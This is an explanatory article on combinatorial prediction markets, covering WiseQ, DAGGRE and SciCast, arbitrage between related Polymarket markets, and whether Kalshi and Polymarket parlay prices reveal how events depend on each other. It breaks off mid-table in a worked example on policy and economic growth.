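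On October 4, the morning after the first presidential debate, market prices implied that Romney had a 17% chance of becoming president. That chance rose to 41% if he won Ohio, 32% if he won Florida and 31% if he won Virginia. His chance of winning all three states was 11%. The published figures imply that his separate chances were about 44% in Florida, 39% in Virginia and 24% in Ohio. If the three results were independent, his chance of winning all three would have been about 4%, and it could not have exceeded 24%, his chance in Ohio. The 11% forecast therefore implied that the results were positively correlated. Here too, it is unclear from the paper how much of that correlation came from the traders and how much was already in the opening prices.

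Traders reshaped some forecasts. The distribution of Obama's electoral votes initially had two peaks, one of them at a total that would have lost him the election. By October 4, it had a single peak between 300 and 350, a range that included his final total. The forecast of new jobs in September also moved, from just above the previous month's 142,000 towards the 114,000 that the government announced on October 5.

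### Replaying the election with other settings

Dudík and colleagues then replayed the trades under different rules. They turned each purchase into an order with a spending limit and a highest acceptable price. Nobody had recorded the highest price a player would have paid, so the researchers drew it at random between the price paid and 1, and repeated this five times. Players in a replay can't react to the new prices or choose other bets, so the results are a rough guide.

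The first choice was the value of b, which sets how far a trade moves the price. The table shows the values of b that gave the best logarithmic scores and the cost of moving a yes/no question from 50% to 60% at each value.

| Questions | Best value of b | Points to move 50% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential | about 3,000 | about 670 |
| All the bets players built | about 1,000 | about 220 |
| Senate, House and governors | about 20 | about 4 |

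The real market used a single b for all its questions, first 1,000, then 500, then 350 in the last days, and this was a poor compromise. The best setting for the presidential questions would have let a player with 1,400 points make only about two such moves, which amounts to giving the opening prices heavy weight. For the other races, the best setting was 150 times lower. Those races had few traders and the least accurate opening prices, so each trade deserved more weight. The most successful quarter of players also put a larger share of their points into those races than other players did.

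In the replays, the market with linked prices had better logarithmic scores than separate books on all three groups of questions, even when each design used its best value of b. The gain was clearest for bets on how many races a party would win, where separate books did worse at every value of b. However, the real market also fell well short of what it could have achieved on those bets.

Linking prices improved the quadratic score, which penalises the squared error of each probability, only on the Senate, House and governors' races. Separate books did slightly better on the presidential questions. Dudík and colleagues weren't surprised, because the LMSR is designed to reward improvements in the logarithmic score. The measured benefit of linking therefore depends partly on which score is used. The two scores differ most when a forecast gives a very low probability to something that happens,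 which the logarithmic score penalises much more heavily.

### Forecasting through a network

Two other public markets let people bet directly on conditional probabilities. *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Laskey, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes DAGGRE, which covered world events from October 2011 to May 2013, and SciCast, which covered science and technology from November 2013 into 2015. Both were open to anyone, had funding from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and used the LMSR with its prices kept in a Bayesian network.

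DAGGRE users could change an estimate, or assume an answer to one question and see every other estimate conditional on it. Hanson wrote in *See Our Combo Markets*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that all the estimates stayed exactly consistent with each other. This wasn't true of ordinary prediction markets at the time, or quite true of WiseQ, whose program repaired only the contradictions it found.

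More than 3,000 people made at least one forecast on DAGGRE, but on an average day about 20 people made about 80 forecasts, with roughly 100 questions open. Conditional forecasts became possible only in October 2012, so for the first 12 of its 20 months DAGGRE was a collection of single-question markets. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016) reports about 300 users a month, who were paid a total of $3,000 a month, or about $10 each on average, with no payment for accuracy.

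SciCast was larger, with more than 10,000 users making about 200 forecasts a day by early 2015. Laskey and colleagues reported in a presentation at that time that small payments for activity caused dramatic spikes in forecasting, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect. They had just started to pay for accuracy instead, giving $2,250 in shopping credit to each of the best 15 forecasters over four months and $225 to each of the next 135. The steep drop between prizes gives forecasters near a cutoff a reason to take risks. Dudík and colleagues had looked for such risk-taking in WiseQ and not found it.

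Laskey and colleagues concentrate on the algorithms, and their paper doesn't give the share of forecasts that were conditional or compare accuracy with and without them. The trials show that a consistent joint forecast over hundreds of questions can stay open to the public for well over a year, but they don't show that conditional forecasts improved the estimates.

Indirect evidence suggests that few SciCast users built long sets of linked bets. To calculate how much a user could still bet, the program went through every question shared by several of the user's bets. If there were too many, it switched to an approximation that could only underestimate the amount. A chain of 20 conditional forecasts, each depending on the question before it, would have been enough to require the approximation. Laskey and colleagues report that the program needed it in very few instances.

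### How much of the joint distribution did people touch?

Even a count of pairs, which leaves out all larger combinations, gives a sense of the task.

| Market | Questions | Pairs of questions | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiseQ, presidential contests | 51 | 1,275 | about 470 purchases of combinations in seven weeks |
| DAGGRE | about 100 | about 5,000 | about 80 forecasts a day |
| SciCast | about 600 | about 180,000 | about 200 forecasts a day |

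More than 800 pairs of states would have had no bet of their own on WiseQ even if every combination its players bought on the presidential race had covered a different pair. Making one forecast for each pair of questions would have taken two months on DAGGRE and about two and a half years on SciCast, longer than SciCast was open. Most forecasts presumably went to single questions rather than pairs.

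Most of these gaps do no harm. For instance, someone has to decide whether the sardine catch is related to drone deliveries, but nobody needs to bet on it. DAGGRE and SciCast recorded such decisions in their networks. Laskey and colleagues show the part of SciCast's network that covered 18 questions about the environment, including sea ice, sardines, sea lions, invasive insects and a global report on biodiversity. The network needed about 1,500 probabilities for these questions, whereas an unrestricted joint distribution needs more than 200 billion.

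The saving came with the usual restriction that users could directly edit a link only between questions in the same cluster. Only 27 of the 153 possible pairs among the 18 questions shared a cluster. For example, the biodiversity report's findings on ecological footprints and on water quality had no direct link, although both depended on other questions in the network, so a user who knew something about how the two findings were related could not express it in a single bet.

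The designers therefore influenced each market differently. WiseQ's designers chose a starting strength for the link between any two states, and players could then change it. In the network markets, users determined the strength of each link, but the network determined which links could exist. Laskey and colleagues say that operators commonly start a new question with equal probabilities whatever the answers to other questions, so it begins with no link to them.

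Hanson was aware of the problem while DAGGRE was running. In the Overcoming Bias post *We Can Do Low Treewidth Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, he wrote that users would need a way to add and delete links, and that a satisfactory solution was still far off. The final version of SciCast partly solved this by letting users add a link when they wanted to make a conditional forecast outside the existing structure, if their bet was large enough. The minimum bet rose with the extra computation the link would require.

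Deleting links is harder because somebody must first adjust the probabilities until the two questions are exactly conditionally independent, and no trader earns anything by doing so. Unused links could pile up until the calculations became too slow to allow new ones. Laskey and colleagues never had to delete a link from SciCast, which suggests that users added few links, or added them mostly between questions that were already closely connected.

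## Do separately listed markets agree with one another?

WiseQ, DAGGRE and SciCast each used one program to price every question, so a bet on one question could move the prices of others. Kalshi and Polymarket mostly give each question its own order book. They leave it to traders to keep the prices of logically related questions coherent, and traders have a reason to do so only when a mismatch is large enough to profit from.

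### A state's winner and the winning margin

For each yes/no question, Polymarket issues a "yes" security and a "no" security, and exactly one of them pays $1. Before the 2024 US presidential election, it had one market on which party would win Georgia and another on the winning margin there, divided into ranges. A Democrat wins Georgia exactly when the margin falls in one of the Democratic ranges, so the "yes" price for a Democratic win should equal the sum of the "yes" prices for those ranges.

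Suppose a Democratic win trades at $0.48, and five Democratic ranges trade at $0.13, $0.11, $0.08, $0.05 and $0.06, for a total of $0.43. A trader can buy all five ranges and a "no" on the Democratic win:

| Purchase | Cost | Payment if the Democrat wins | Payment otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each Democratic range | $0.43 | $1 | $0 |
| "No" on a Democratic win | $0.52 | $0 | $1 |
| Total | $0.95 | $1 | $1 |

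The trader makes five cents whoever wins, and the purchases push the two markets back into line. But the trade takes six separate purchases, and if each costs one cent more than the midpoint between the buying and selling prices, the set costs $1.01 and the profit is gone. The two markets can then stay five cents apart indefinitely. Prices may also move before the trader has finished buying, leaving them with an ordinary bet whose result depends on the outcome. With an exact LMSR, buying a margin range automatically raises the price of a win.

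### A year of arbitrage on Polymarket

Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, looked for such gaps in Polymarket markets that ended between April 2024 and April 2025. They defined two kinds of arbitrage. Market rebalancing arbitrage is possible within one market when the "yes" and "no" prices for a question don't add up to $1, or when the "yes" prices of a full set of mutually exclusive answers don't. Combinatorial arbitrage uses two related markets, as in the Georgia example.

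Finding the first kind takes only arithmetic, because Polymarket groups the answers. To find the second kind, the researchers had to work out which markets were related. They paired markets with the same topic and end date, and reduced each market to its four most traded answers plus "anything else". They then asked a language model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, to list every combination of answers that could come true together. Two unrelated markets with three answers each allow nine combinations, and related ones allow fewer.

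The 305 political markets that ended on election day formed 46,360 pairs. The model marked 1,576 of them as related, a program cut these to 374 that seemed to allow arbitrage, and a check by hand left 13. Another 2,267 pairs from the rest of the year produced none. Some of the rejected pairs were the model's mistakes, such as confusing the Senate with the House. Others were related, but too weakly for arbitrage. For example, winning a swing state makes winning the presidency more likely but doesn't ensure it, so no set of trades on the two markets guarantees a profit.

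Gaps were common within single markets. At some point in the year, prices did not add up to $1 for "yes" and "no" on 7,051 of 17,218 questions, or across all the answers in 662 of 1,578 markets with several answers. Saguillo and colleagues estimated that traders made about $10.6 million from the yes/no gaps and $29 million from the gaps in markets with several answers. Trades between related markets earned only about $95,000, from five of the 13 pairs.

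Gaps between markets appeared mostly when few people were trading, and the maximum possible profit from one averaged around $100. Traders also had to notice that two differently worded markets were related. The most profitable pair, at about $60,000, combined a market on the Republican candidate's winning margin with one on which party would control the presidency, the Senate and the House. The second market was a joint forecast of three events, and its prices for all the outcomes with a Republican president should have had the same total as the prices for the Republican margins.

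### How much of the $40 million was arbitrage?

*Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) applied stricter rules to the same twelve months and found $291,424. Much of the difference comes from timing. Saguillo and colleagues treated an account's purchases as one trade even if they were half an hour or more apart. Someone who buys "yes" at $0.45, waits for good news and then buys "no" at $0.50 has a guaranteed profit of five cents, but risked a loss while waiting. Gebele and colleagues counted only sets of securities that a trader assembled within ten minutes, or within about ten seconds if the trader then exchanged them through Polymarket's conversion tool.

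They also left out trades that paired "yes" with "no" on one question, because Polymarket shows the same order book from both sides. In a week of data from May 2026, the two sides mirrored each other exactly apart from 20 isolated errors in the data feed. The lower figure is therefore the better guide to how much risk-free profit was available, although it misses traders who took longer to complete a genuine arbitrage.

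The conversion tool makes some mispricings quicker to profit from than others. Suppose exactly one of three candidates, A, B and C, will win. A "no" on A and a "no" on B together pay $2 if C wins and $1 otherwise, the same as $1 in cash plus a "yes" on C. Polymarket lets traders swap the first bundle for the second at any time, so a trader who buys the two "no" securities too cheaply can collect most of the money at once. It offers no swap in the other direction, so a trader who buys all three "yes" securities for $0.97 has to hold them until the result to earn three cents.

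Polymarket's tool works only among the answers of one market, so it would not have helped the Georgia trader. In hours sampled from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 36 gaps that the tool can close and 2,098 that it can't. Kalshi's remedy is to return part of a trader's deposit when their securities cannot all lose.

Markets on basketball games have no such tool between them. A team that wins by two or more points has won the game, so a security on the larger margin should never cost more than one on the win. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, checked this every few seconds for 173 professional games. They found 290 exploitable violations, nearly all during play, with a median duration of 16 seconds. A trader who put up to $100 into each would have made about $560 in total. In three-quarters of the cases, too few securities were on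 offer to spend the full $100.

Before the games began, prices broke the rule only 0.003% of the time, but the test is lenient. If a bet on a win costs $0.60, any price up to $0.60 for a bet on winning by the larger margin passes. The typical gap between buying and selling prices was about 4% before games and 10% during them, so two prices could be inconsistent by several cents without anyone being able to profit.

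### When the same question is not the same question

Prices also differ between exchanges, contrary to the law of one price, which holds that identical goods should cost the same everywhere. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price in Prediction Markets* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) compared 102,275 events, excluding sports, on ten platforms between 2018 and August 2025. Since exchanges share no identifiers for events, the study used software to select markets with similar subjects, dates and text, and language models to compare their settlement rules. About 6% of the events had an equivalent or logically related market on another platform. Even among the most heavily traded of these, prices typically differed by 2% to 4% after trading costs.

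Some of these differences come from the wording. Kalshi and Polymarket both list markets on the highest temperature in New York City, but Kalshi uses the weather station in Central Park and Polymarket uses the one at LaGuardia Airport. The stations often record different temperatures, so both prices can be right. Both the matching software and the person who checked its work treated the two markets as the same.

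Polymarket settled its market on Trump winning the 2024 presidential election when the major news networks called the race, and Kalshi settled its market when he was inaugurated. Before election night, their prices differed by about $0.03 on average, and by as much as $0.07 for sustained periods.

The Polymarket security pays whenever Kalshi's does, unless the networks call the race for the loser. It also pays if the networks name Trump the winner but someone else takes office, so it should cost slightly more. If the price difference measured the probability of that outcome, a three-cent gap would mean a 3% chance, which is hard to believe. The gap more probably reflects the difficulty of trading on both exchanges, which had largely separate customers at the time. A trader who thought Polymarket's price was too low could buy "yes" there and "no" on Kalshi, but would have to leave money on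 Kalshi until January.

Locking up traders' money affects prices even on a single exchange. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) gives the example of a "no" security on which $1,000 would earn about 4.2%, but only after most of a year. Its price of about $0.96 could be mistaken for a 4% chance that the event will happen, but traders might think the chance is much smaller and have better uses for their money. Because of such complications, *Two Models of Event Finality* (2026) compares numbers from Polymarket and Kalshi only after matching the meaning, dates and end points of their contracts.

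### Using language models to find related markets

In *Semantic Trading*, Capponi, Gliozzo and Zhu (2025) looked for weaker links among 778 yes/no questions from Polymarket, mostly from April to July 2025. Software sorted the questions into groups of about ten, and a language model picked pairs that it predicted would have the same outcome or opposite outcomes. The researchers compared these predictions with the actual outcomes. They ran the procedure 30 times for each month.

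| | April | May | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 62% | 61% | 73% | 51% |
| Average trading return | 25% | 9% | 48% | −12% |

These accuracy figures need a benchmark. If 80% of questions end in "no", for example, two unrelated questions have the same outcome 68% of the time (0.80² + 0.20²), so a program that always answered "same" would score 68%. One of Capponi and colleagues' examples also has a logical flaw. The model paired "Will Trump increase tariffs on Canada before May?" with a question on whether he would remove them, and predicted opposite outcomes. The two events can't both happen, but if he left tariffs alone, both answers would be "no".

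When one market in a pair settled, the trading rule bought the side of the other market that the model's prediction favoured. It made a profit in three of the four months, which suggests that prices were slow to reflect news from related markets. But the calculation ignored trading costs, and the 30 runs for each month used the same questions, so they are not independent tests. The model also gave only a direction and a confidence score for each pair, not joint probabilities.

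### Links that no listed price reflects

Even if the winner and margin prices matched exactly in both Georgia and Pennsylvania, they would not show whether the party that wins Georgia is likely to win Pennsylvania too. As with the Senate and House securities, they would only set limits on the chance that one party wins both. If the Democrats are at $0.48 in Georgia and $0.50 in Pennsylvania, their chance of winning both could be anything from zero to 0.48.

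Sometimes another listed market depends on both events. Suppose the Democratic candidate will become president if and only if they win both Georgia and Pennsylvania. The presidency security is then equivalent to a parlay on the two states. If it trades at $0.30, the states appear to be linked, because independence would give 0.48 × 0.50 = 0.24. The difference is six cents, but if the presidency price is off by up to three cents, as prices on different exchanges often are, the true difference could be anywhere from three to nine cents. For most pairs of questions, such as Georgia's winner and next month's inflation rate, no single-event security depends on both outcomes, so even perfectly accurate prices would not show how they are related.

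## Do parlay prices show how events depend on each other?

A parlay on Georgia's winner and next month's inflation rate would show how the two are related if its price measured what traders believe. An exchange that lists single events and every parlay on them has a complete market, so an observer might be able to read the joint distribution from its prices. Kalshi has offered parlays since late September 2025 and Polymarket opened them to all its customers in August 2026, so there are now millions of prices to test this with. Most of them are too imprecise, or too inflated by dealers' markups, to measure dependence, but trades in two-event parlays look more promising.

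### A market made to order

A customer picks the events and chooses whether to bet for or against each one. Kalshi creates a market for that exact combination, dealers answer with prices, and the customer accepts one or walks away. Exchanges call this a request for quote (RFQ). The market for a combination doesn't exist until someone asks for it, as Nechepurenko (2026) explains in *On-Demand Combinatorial Event Markets on Kalshi*.

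Federal rules forbid the exchanges from taking a side in any trade, according to Moshrefi and colleagues, so outside trading firms sell the parlays on both Kalshi and Polymarket. In *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* (Chernikova, 2026), the economist Eric Zitzewitz says that answering requests for parlays is one of the main things institutions do on such exchanges.

Each of these dealers uses their own model, whereas Hanson's market maker works from one shared distribution. When a customer buys a parlay, other prices change only if someone decides to change them. The dependence between events implied by a quote starts out as one dealer's estimate.

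Kalshi plans to use the same procedure outside sport. In November 2026 it published instructions for on-request markets on the weather at a chosen place and time, and on whether a concert will go ahead (Gouker 2026, *Kalshi Eyes On-Demand Prediction Markets For Concerts, Weather, And Maybe Flights*). In these markets, dealers would price single events, not combinations.

### How much people trade them

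Parlays grew from under 3% of Kalshi's trading volume to about 22% in their first six months. On September 12 and 13, 2026, the first full weekend of the professional football season, they made up $2.97 billion of the $4.89 billion traded, or 61% (Ramsey and Gouker 2026, *Parlays Propel Kalshi To Back-To-Back Volume Records To Open Football Season*). Chernikova reports that in the 30 days before November 20, parlays and sports contracts together made up about 85% of volume, and finance and economics less than 1%.

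Polymarket opened its parlays to everyone on the day Kalshi began charging the dealers who supply parlays (Tupikova, *Polymarket Opens Parlays to Everyone as Kalshi Starts Charging Makers*, 2026). A month later, parlays accounted for nearly all the weekly growth of Polymarket's US exchange (DeFi Rate, *Prediction Market Volume Nears $20B as Polymarket US Takes Bigger Share*, 2026). Kalshi and Polymarket's two exchanges traded $19.46 billion that week, 80.5% of it on Kalshi (ReadWrite, *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B*, 2026).

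These volumes count the $1 that each security could pay, not the price the customer paid, which is far lower for long shots. On Saturday, September 19, Kalshi had a record day of $3.01 billion. Long-shot parlays made up 38% of that, but customers had staked only $4.1 million on them, an average price of about a third of a cent (Tupikova, 2026, *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday*). The total wagered is a better measure of the money involved, and *Kalshi Parlay Fees Estimated at $400 Million, Net Losses About $609 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts it at about $7.1 billion for Kalshi parlays by early November.

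### Quotes that no joint distribution fits

A quote is useful for measuring dependence only if the gap between the buying and selling prices is small. In Rana and colleagues' sample, where the gap averaged 11.89 cents for parlays and 5.12 cents for single events, it was widest for parlays on few events:

| Events in the parlay | Parlays sampled | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43 | 24.30 cents |
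| 3 | 58 | 22.19 cents |
| 4 | 56 | 14.73 cents |
| 5 or more | 392 | 8.60 cents |

The gap between a dealer's buying and selling prices presumably narrows in cents as parlays get longer, because long parlays are cheap. But two-event parlays isolate the dependence between a single pair of events, and a 24-cent gap can hide it. Suppose a bet on a party winning the Senate costs $0.60, a bet on it winning the House costs $0.50, and a dealer sells the parlay at $0.52 and buys it at $0.28. The parlay is worth $0.30 if the two results are independent and $0.50 if the party never wins the House without the Senate. A trader who knows which is true can't profit at either price, so that knowledge doesn't affect the prices.

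Competition between dealers barely narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. The sampled parlays averaged 4.5 quotes each, but combining the best buying and selling prices from any dealer reduced the average gap by only 0.19 cents.

Rana and colleagues also asked for prices on 33 parlays that should combine independent events, pairing each of three basketball events with each of eleven tennis events. If the events are independent, each parlay is worth the product of its two prices. All 33 quotes were higher than that, and 13 were higher than the price of the cheaper event, which is impossible under any joint distribution. In the worst case, the quote was 80 cents for a parlay of a basketball event at 82 cents and a tennis event at 14 cents. That parlay would be worth 11.5 cents if the events were independent, and it can't be worth more than 14.

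All 13 impossible quotes involved six of the tennis events. For four others, priced at 17, 42, 79 and 82 cents, every quote was within about five cents of the product, whichever basketball event was in the parlay. Dealers may have had a proper price for only some matches. They may also have quoted prices nobody would accept on bets they didn't want, or tennis prices may have moved between measurements. Thirty-three quotes built from fourteen events are too few to tell which explanation is right.

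Traders cannot always profit from an impossible quote. If 80 cents was the price at which a customer could buy the parlay, traders could profit only by selling at that price, and no dealer was offering to buy there. A customer would do better to buy the tennis security for 14 cents, since it pays whenever the parlay does. The dealer would therefore make no sale, but arbitrage would not push the quote down.

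### What customers actually paid

Customers can refuse bad quotes, so completed trades should be a better guide than quotes. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, studied 12,639 parlay trades on Kalshi between April 29 and May 13, 2026. Each parlay combined the winners of different games in professional basketball, baseball or ice hockey, so its events were close to independent. Moshrefi compared each parlay's price with the product of its events' latest individual prices, all at most five minutes old. Every event's market was between 30 minutes and four hours from closing, when single-event prices matched how often the events happened.

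For parlays on two, three or four events, the median price was within 1% of the product of the individual events' prices. It was 1% above the product for five events, 7% above for eight, 22% above for ten and 31% above for eleven, although the longest parlays had fewer than 70 trades. Relative to the product, the median price rose by roughly 3% with each added event.

These results suggest that short parlay prices can show when events are linked. A pair of independent events traded at about the right price, so a pair from the same game that trades well above the product of the two events' separate prices probably does so because the events are linked. The wide gaps and absurd quotes in Rana and colleagues' samples may come from combinations that few people want to bet on.

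For long parlays, the markup looks just like dependence, so someone who took ten-event prices at face value would conclude that unrelated games tend to go the same way. Small errors in the single-event prices also multiply. Ten independent events at 57 cents each make a parlay worth 0.36 cents. At 58 cents each, the parlay is worth 19% more, so a one-cent error on each event changes its value by nearly as much as the whole excess that Moshrefi found at ten events. Random errors would roughly cancel over thousands of trades, so they don't explain the steady rise, but they would hide any sign of dependence in a single long parlay.

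Moshrefi also checked how often the parlays won. Those priced at 30 cents won about 24% of the time, and those priced at 40 cents about 30%. This is hard to reconcile with the first result, that prices of short parlays matched the product of accurate single-event prices. A 30-cent parlay usually has few events, so it should have won about 30% of the time. However, the sample covers only 15 days, and many parlays shared the same games, so a few upsets could have made many of them lose.

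Customers' losses are a broader check. EconoTimes reports estimated net losses of $609 million on the $7.1 billion wagered, plus about $400 million in fees. Before fees, customers paid about 9% more than their parlays returned. Including fees, they lost about 14 cents of every dollar wagered.

Moshrefi lists possible reasons for the markup but can't distinguish between them with these data. Dealers may charge for the risk that they have misjudged the joint probability, or customers may overpay because they enjoy a small chance of a large win. Kalshi adds its fees on top of the price, so they probably don't explain the markup in this sample.

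### Which combinations get a price

A customer who buys one parlay on ten events has no reason to buy the 1,012 smaller parlays whose prices a full joint distribution would also need. As a result, prices exist only for the parlays that customers happened to want.

Nechepurenko counted 7.6 million new parlay markets on Kalshi in the week from August 15 to August 22, 2026, with an average of 8.7 events each. In the busiest hour, customers' requests created 237,403. The parlays drew on 83,701 different bets on single events. The median bet appeared in 19 parlays, and the most popular appeared in more than a million, or about one in seven parlays. Nechepurenko calculates that the parlays were as concentrated as if customers had used about 720 bets equally often. About 95% of the parlays came from one of Kalshi's three lists of eligible events, a list that mixes categories.

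Only 35% of these markets had any trading when Nechepurenko retrieved the data. In the other 4.9 million, someone asked for a combination and nobody bought it. The record doesn't show why. Customers may have disliked the price or only been curious.

The parlays that did trade seldom traded more than once or twice. These figures come from the week of Kalshi data that Moshrefi and colleagues collected in September:

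| Events in the parlay | Different parlays traded | Trades | Trades per parlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 433,523 | 1,823,930 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 620,882 | 1,541,252 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 577,760 | 1,037,221 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 294,773 | 521,054 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 52,748 | 77,124 | 1.5 |

The price of a bet on a popular single event is informative because many traders have had the chance to correct it. When a parlay trades only once, one dealer proposed the price and one customer accepted it. That shows only that the customer thought the parlay was worth the money, either because they knew something about how the events were linked or because they liked the payout.

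Concentration might help trading cover many of the links between the most popular events, although neither study counts how many. A set of 720 events has about 259,000 pairs, and people traded more than that many two-event parlays in a single week.

### Learning the links from one day's trades

Rana and colleagues replayed Kalshi's basketball trades of March 7, 2026 to try to learn dependence from parlay prices. The six games had 732 single-event markets, 73 to 135 per game, on outcomes such as the winner, the margin and individual players' statistics. For each game, ParlayMarket started with no links between events and went through the day's trades in order, adjusting its links to fit the prices customers had paid, so any dependence it ended up with came from those prices.

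The researchers first had to remove the markup, which would have made every link look too strong, so they used parlays that combine some events happening with others not happening. In the earlier distribution, winning the Senate is worth $0.60, winning both chambers $0.45 and winning only the Senate $0.15. If every price is two cents too high, the Senate bet costs $0.62 and the "Senate only" bet costs $0.17. Subtracting the second price from the first gives the correct $0.45 for both chambers because the markups cancel.

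The two markups cancel only if they are equal. Suppose the markup is two cents on the single event but six cents on the parlay, which is plausible given how much wider the parlay gaps are. The same subtraction gives 0.62 − 0.21 = $0.41, which makes the link look too weak. The method also can't remove the markup from a parlay in which every event has to happen, because there is nothing to subtract. Rana and colleagues report that the program did worse without the correction, but not how much markup remained after it.

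The replay assumed that a customer would take ParlayMarket's quote only if it was no higher than the price they had paid. The quote was higher for 27% of the trades, because the program's estimate of the parlay's value was above the dealer's price. On the remaining trades, the program had a better ratio of average return to variability than the dealers (1.00 against 0.72), but Rana and colleagues calculated that ratio from only five hourly returns, far too few to show that one pricing method is safer than another.

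None of these numbers tests whether the links were right. That would require comparing the program's joint probabilities with how often the events happened together. Six games allow very few such comparisons, because each game shows only once whether a given pair of events happens together.

### The exchange's design and the customers' tastes

Some of these problems come from the way exchanges sell parlays. Dealers share no joint distribution, so they can quote a parlay above the price of one of its events. Each combination also has few sellers, and the gaps stay wide even when several reply. Rana and colleagues argue that an RFQ market can't avoid these problems. If the exchange admits more dealers, it gets more quotes but also more thinly funded firms that may not withstand losses. Cautious quotes protect dealers from better-informed customers but are poor estimates of probability. Allowing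 fewer combinations helps dealers manage their risk but removes bets that customers want. The argument rests on incentives, and the researchers did not test it by varying an exchange's rules.

Fees would remain under almost any design. An automated market maker that had to cover its costs would also add a margin to its quotes.

Other problems come from what people want to bet on. On the weekend Ramsey and Gouker examined, nearly half of the 19.5 million events in customers' parlays were football bets, and parlays on 11 or more events made up 47% of parlay volume. Long combinations appeal to people who want a large payout from a small stake. Unrelated games are mostly independent, so pricing combinations of them accurately would reveal nothing of interest. The useful links are within a game, for example between a quarterback's passing yards and his team's win. Players' statistics made up 44%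 of the football bets in parlays that Sunday, so customers do bet on events of this kind.

A better market maker would not change these tastes. WiseQ linked its prices and covered an election, but its players still concentrated on a few swing states. Dealers and bettors may both contribute to the markup. Dealers can charge it because few of them compete, and they may be able to charge more on long parlays because the customers for those care less about price. Longshot bettors also pay too much in single-event markets, and Zitzewitz told Chernikova that some institutions now trade against them there.

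### Data that would settle it

Short parlays within a single game or a single election are the place to start. An observer would want dealers' prices for all four combinations of two events at the same moment, because these must add up to $1 apart from the markup. Suppose the four quotes for the Senate and House are as follows:

| Combination | Quote | Subtracting 3 cents from each | Dividing each by the total |
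|---|---|---|---|
| Both chambers | $0.48 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Senate only | $0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| House only | $0.08 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Neither | $0.38 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Total | $1.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The observer doesn't know whether dealers add the same number of cents or the same percentage to each price, so the table shows both cases. If dealers add the same number of cents, the chance of winning both chambers is 15 percentage points higher than it would be if the two results were independent. If they add the same percentage, it is 13 points higher. The size of the link is slightly uncertain, but the link is clear in both cases. An observer who had only the price of the parlay on both chambers and the two single-event prices would have to guess the markup.

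Parlays on unrelated games could provide a separate estimate of the markup. If pairs of events from different games sell at 1% above the product of the single-event prices, and similar pairs from the same game sell at 20% above it, most of the 20% gap comes from dependence. The two groups of parlays need to have similar prices, numbers of events and time left before the result, because Moshrefi found that markups vary with the number of events and that single-event prices become unreliable in the last ten minutes.

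The public record makes this hard to study. Nechepurenko could see that a parlay had some volume, but not when it traded or how many times. Kalshi also announced 1,487,330 new parlays on its live feed during the week, but only 276,177 of them matched parlays in its searchable records for the same period. Researchers would also want the quotes that customers turned down, since completed trades show only the prices that somebody accepted.

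Parlay prices are easier to test in sport than in elections, because similar games take place hundreds of times a year. Suppose two events in a basketball game each have a 50% chance, and dealers price a parlay on them as if both happen 30% of the time instead of the 25% that independence implies. About 300 games would be enough to distinguish 30% from 25% with reasonable confidence, and a professional basketball season has more than a thousand.

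## What can joint prices forecast, and what can they not?

If parlay markets improved enough for a forecaster to read an accurate joint distribution from their prices, the forecaster could say how many of a group of events are likely to happen and work out in advance how each result should change the rest of the forecast. The forecaster still couldn't tell from the prices what would happen if somebody intervened to change one of the events.

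### Forecasting a total

Suppose a party's securities in five swing-state races each trade at $0.50. The expected number of wins is 5 × 0.50 = 2.5 no matter how the races are linked, but the chance of any particular total depends on how they are linked. The table compares independent races, races that always go the same way, and a case in between. In that middle case, the party is equally likely to have a good night, when it has a 70% chance of winning each race, or a bad night, when it has a 30% chance.

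| Races won | Independent | Good or bad night | Always the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 8.5% | 50% |
| One | 15.6% | 19.4% | 0% |
| Two | 31.3% | 22.1% | 0% |
| Three | 31.3% | 22.1% | 0% |
| Four | 15.6% | 19.4% | 0% |
| Five | 3.1% | 8.5% | 50% |

The chance of winning all five is 1 in 32 if the races are independent, about 1 in 12 in the middle case, and 1 in 2 if they all go the same way.

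The chance of winning at least three races is 50% in every column, but only because each race is priced at exactly $0.50. If each price were $0.60, the chance would be 68% if the races were independent and 60% if they always went the same way. So a forecaster who treats linked races as independent will be too confident in the favourite.

If only the total matters, an exchange can list five securities on it instead of 31, but those five prices don't show which races' results are correlated.

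### Revising the forecast after one result

In the middle case, a parlay on any two races is worth 0.50 × 0.49 + 0.50 × 0.09 = $0.29. Dividing by $0.50 gives a 58% chance of winning the second race if the party wins the first. After that first win, the other four securities should rise to $0.58 and the expected total from 2.5 to 3.32. A second win should raise the remaining three to $0.64 and the expected total to 3.91. Each win makes it more likely that the party is having a good night, with the chance rising from 50% to 70% after the first win and to 84% after the second.

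The forecaster can make all these calculations before the polls close, and an exact LMSR would make the revisions automatically.

Forecasts that depend on unlikely conditions are much less reliable. If a parlay's price is off by two cents, the conditional probability is off by four percentage points when the condition costs $0.50, and by 40 points when it costs $0.05.

### A policy that does nothing

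Nobody trades on whether a party has a good election night, but that shared cause links the races and makes the joint forecast useful. Such a hidden cause can also mislead anyone who uses a conditional price to decide what to do.

Suppose the economy is equally likely to be strong or weak, and traders don't know which. The government has an 80% chance of adopting a certain policy if the economy is strong and a 20% chance if it is weak. The chance of growth is then 70% in a strong economy and 30% in a weak one, whatever the government does.

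| Economy | Policy | Probability | Chance of growth | Probability with growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Adopted | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Weak | Adopted | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Strong | Not adopted | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
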